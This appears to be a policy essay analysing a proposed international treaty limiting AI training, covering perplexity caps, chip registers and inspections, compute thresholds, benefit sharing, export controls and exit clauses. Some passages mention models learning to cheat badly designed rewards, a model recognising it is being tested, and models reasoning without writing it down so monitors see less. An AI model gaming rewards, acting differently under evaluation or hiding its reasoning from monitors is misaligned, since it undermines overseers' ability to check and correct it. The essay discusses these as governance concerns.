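A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit on perplexity would have missed almost all the progress in between.

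Kaplan also argues that developers could make a model's perplexity look worse without making the product worse. They could, for example, change how they finish pretraining or train the model on a slightly different task. Customers do not pay for low perplexity, so the company would lose nothing. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z gives any text containing one a probability of zero, so its perplexity on that text is infinite, although the model may be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but might not be able to tell a subtler one from an honest change of method.

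The remaining objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier because a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. He cites Anthropic's tests of four recent models that went through the second stage together. Misbehaviour scores fell from 3.19 for the model with the weakest pretraining to 2.67 for the one with the strongest. The evidence is thin, as Kaplan partly acknowledges, because the four scores are close together and the best-behaved model was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. OpenAI has the opposite worry, that stronger pretraining lets models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which leaves less for monitors to read.

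Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit if a competent outsider enforces it. They worry more about what would happen when it ended, because companies would keep discovering better methods without using them, and capability could jump if someone broke or relaxed the limit.

Kaplan would track loss together with finished models' capability, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise argues that monitoring and AI's share of the work deserve at least as much attention as performance. But testing finished models comes too late for a treaty meant to stop dangerous ones from being built. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit capability, but settled on limiting calculation because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

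### What inspectors and satellites could see

| Method | What it can show | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | How many chips each owner has and where | Ordinary stocktaking for new chips; harder for old or smuggled ones |
| Satellite images and power records | Where large data centres are and roughly how many chips they can run | In use |
| Inspection of data centres | Whether the declared chips are there and how they are connected | Feasible once governments allow it |
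| Review of training code and records | What a run is for and how large it is | Feasible, but rivals have no tested procedure |
| Chips that report their location | Whether a chip has moved | Early products |
| Chips that report or limit what they calculate | Whether someone is training a model, and how large the run is | Research stage |

Chips are in some ways easier to track than nuclear material. Each one can have a serial number, so a register can be exact, whereas the measurement error at a large plutonium plant is larger than the amount needed for a bomb. A few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, so inspectors could start counting at the factory. They would still have to find the chips sold before the register began, and each government would suspect the other of hiding some.

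A register does not show whether chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, and the same chip can switch between the two within a day. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant features on the chips will eventually distinguish these uses, but they expect inspectors to need continuing physical access at first. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, mentions a more ambitious idea, in which members hold keys to one another's AI hardware and can halt it by withholding them, but does not assume that it will be available.

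Location is simpler to check. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so if a chip answers a server within a thousandth of a second, it is at most 150 kilometres from that server. Nvidia announced similar software in December 2025, but it is optional, so owners who want to hide a chip will not install it.

Inspections could also expose some of a company's most valuable secrets, because the draft gives inspectors supervised access to all the code and data behind a run in the middle band. Inspectors could remember a method even though they could not take storage devices away. Armed forces and intelligence services use the same kinds of chips, so Coe and Vaynman's dilemma about inspections would apply to some of the buildings inspected.

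### Does training leave a trace?

Scientists could detect illegal CFC-11 from another country because the gas escaped, travelled on the wind and had hardly any lawful source. Training an AI model releases nothing comparable. Outsiders can observe a data centre's electricity use and heat, but they can't tell from these alone whether it is training a model or serving millions of customers, because both use electricity and give off heat.

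Large training runs can produce a more specific signal: power demand that rises when thousands of chips calculate together and falls when they pause to exchange results. Someone with access to the power supply might recognise this pattern, but an operator could hide it by using batteries or giving the chips pointless work during the pauses.

The size of the run matters even more. A thousand H100s running at 40 per cent of top speed reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month. With cooling, they need a little over 1 megawatt, which an ordinary office or warehouse site may already use. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time takes about 100,000 chips and more than 100 megawatts, which is hard to hide from satellites. Compliance with a high threshold is therefore easy to monitor from outside, but capable models can be trained below it. Lowering the threshold would cover more of them but make monitoring depend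 on registers and inspections.

A product more capable than the rules allow would also be evidence of a violation, but it may be released late or never. According to 机器之心, Anthropic had an internal model in August 2026 with almost the same loss as Fable 5.2, which it had not yet released. Its best internal model in November scored 186.3 for capability, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2. Anthropic published these figures voluntarily, but a government running a secret project would have no reason to do so.

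Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit "embedded" evaluators, outsiders with access similar to that of employees, who would test models before release. These evaluators could detect much that satellites cannot. But the arrangement depends on each company's consent, and neither has promised to admit evaluators from China.

### Critics of the nuclear comparison

Scher and colleagues borrow much from nuclear treaties, including the NPT's preamble and the exchange of site data under the first START treaty. Michael Horowitz objected to this kind of comparison in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). He considers AI closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to a weapon, because it improves many other things. On that view, an AI agreement resembles a ban on all motor vehicles, which nobody seriously proposed between the wars.

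In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that governments could keep powerful AI in a few hands as the cost of training falls. They argue that trying would also be dangerous, because a society that depends on a few protected models suffers more when one of them fails. They would rather make society resilient to misuse. Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may always be cheaper than the defence against them.

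In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker concluded that checking an agreement on large-scale AI training could become about as manageable as checking nuclear arms control if governments prepare well in advance. In particular, they would need secure ways to examine hardware without exposing secrets, and an early, incomplete inspection system that they could expand quickly.

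The critics are right that nuclear treaties never required countries to give up a large part of their future growth, but the draft does not ban AI as such. The falling cost of training is a stronger objection, because it would defeat the agreement even if every government wanted it to succeed. Uranium enrichment has also become cheaper, but far more slowly.

### Paying for forgone growth

A limit that lowered output by 1 per cent would cost China, whose economy is roughly $20 trillion, about $200 billion a year. The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund will have $695 million for the three years from 2027, or about $232 million a year for all developing countries. China's annual loss would be more than 850 times the fund's annual budget. If the limit instead reduced growth from 3 per cent to 2, the annual loss would start at about $200 billion and reach $2.5 trillion after ten years.

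A fund like the Montreal Protocol's could not cover such sums. The United States would not pay China $200 billion a year, and it would have large losses of its own. The two governments would join only if they feared unrestricted AI more than they valued the growth. Paying countries that cannot train leading models is more plausible, because they would lose less by signing.

Most proposals offer these countries a share of AI's benefits. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), by Claire Dennis and colleagues, distinguishes between sharing the resources for building AI, such as chips and data, access to finished systems, and the profits. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) suggests that the United States and its allies share benefits with countries that accept rules on safety and on the spread of dangerous AI. The MIRI draft offers new members security and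 access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

The objection is the one that critics raise against civilian nuclear assistance, that help may spread the very capability the agreement restricts. The risk differs a good deal between the forms of help:

| What a country receives | Could it keep the benefit after leaving? | Could it train forbidden models with it? |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Yes | Only if it can buy chips |
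| Use of a model over the internet | No | Partly, by training its own model on the answers |
| A copy of the model | Yes | Partly, by training it further |
| Chips | Yes, unless others can disable them | Yes, with enough of them |

Online access is the safest form of help that countries can use directly, and it is cheap to provide because the company has already paid to develop the model. But a government whose hospitals and tax offices relied on an American or Chinese model would have to trust that country not to cut it off, so it may insist on chips instead. The draft would put any large cluster under inspection, which reduces the risk, but a government could still expel the inspectors later.

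### Chip controls and trade measures

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extended American chip controls on China by requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese developers had been renting chips abroad that they could not import, which was leakage in the older regimes' terms, although no goods crossed a border.

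Like the Montreal Protocol's trade bans, these controls deny outsiders something they need. They also require some of the procedures that an agreement would use. To follow the November rule, for example, a data centre operator must know who is renting its chips.

The chip controls, however, have a different purpose from the Montreal trade bans. A country could end the bans against it by joining the Protocol or by showing that it followed the rules anyway. China cannot end the chip controls in a similar way, because there is no agreement for it to join and the United States uses the controls partly to protect its lead. The controls punish China for being a rival, so they give it no reason to restrain its AI companies.

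Export controls on chips may make an agreement harder to reach by encouraging China to make its own. Outsiders would find it harder to count chips from a Chinese supply chain than from one that runs through Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Domestic production would also weaken any later threat to withhold chips, just as the ability to make CFCs at home weakened the Montreal Protocol's trade bans against India and China.

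The United States could still use the controls in negotiations by offering to lift them if China joins an agreement. Under the MIRI draft, members may own chips that outsiders cannot, provided they keep large clusters in monitored sites. On those terms, China would get more chips by joining than by staying out, and the embargo would work much like Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol. The United States would have to accept that the chips would make China stronger if the agreement collapsed.

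### How a limit would end

Finke examined the exit clauses of arms and environmental treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement. The clauses mainly cover members that want to leave early, and none sets out criteria for ending the treaty once it has achieved its purpose. This omission matters more for AI than for ozone, because most people who support a limit on AI hope to lift it one day, while hardly anyone wants CFCs back.

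A good condition for relaxing the limit would track the real danger, be easy to verify, leave governments some freedom and have worked before. Finke ranks tracking the danger first, because lifting the limit safely could bring large benefits. But the conditions that best reflect the danger are also the easiest to dispute. For example, Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until a research field has been solving AI safety problems for years and there is an established consensus that its methods work. Companies with billions at stake would try to hasten that consensus, and a government that was behind in AI might try to prevent it.

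A fixed term avoids this argument but lets companies prepare for the day it ends. If training methods kept improving by a factor of three a year during a three-year limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a run at the limit would by the end produce a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start. Companies could scale up from there as soon as the term expired. Larsen and colleagues worry about this jump in capability.

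Finke recommends combining the two. The limit would last for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it after the period ends. Governments could then sign before anyone knew what safe development required, but they would postpone the hardest part of the negotiation. They would also have to settle what happens if the organisation cannot agree. A single government could, by refusing to agree, prolong a limit that continues by default or end one that lapses by default.

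Members could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, on four months' notice. Finke bases this figure on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement suddenly acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest large data centre so far took about four months to build, so a member that gave notice at once could resume training by the time the outsider was ready. The notice period is shorter than about 70 per cent of those in a sample of 86 international agreements.

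The same notice would give the other members little protection if the United States or China left. Either country would already have the data centres and could begin a large training run on the day its notice expired. The other of the two would have to spend those four months preparing to do the same.
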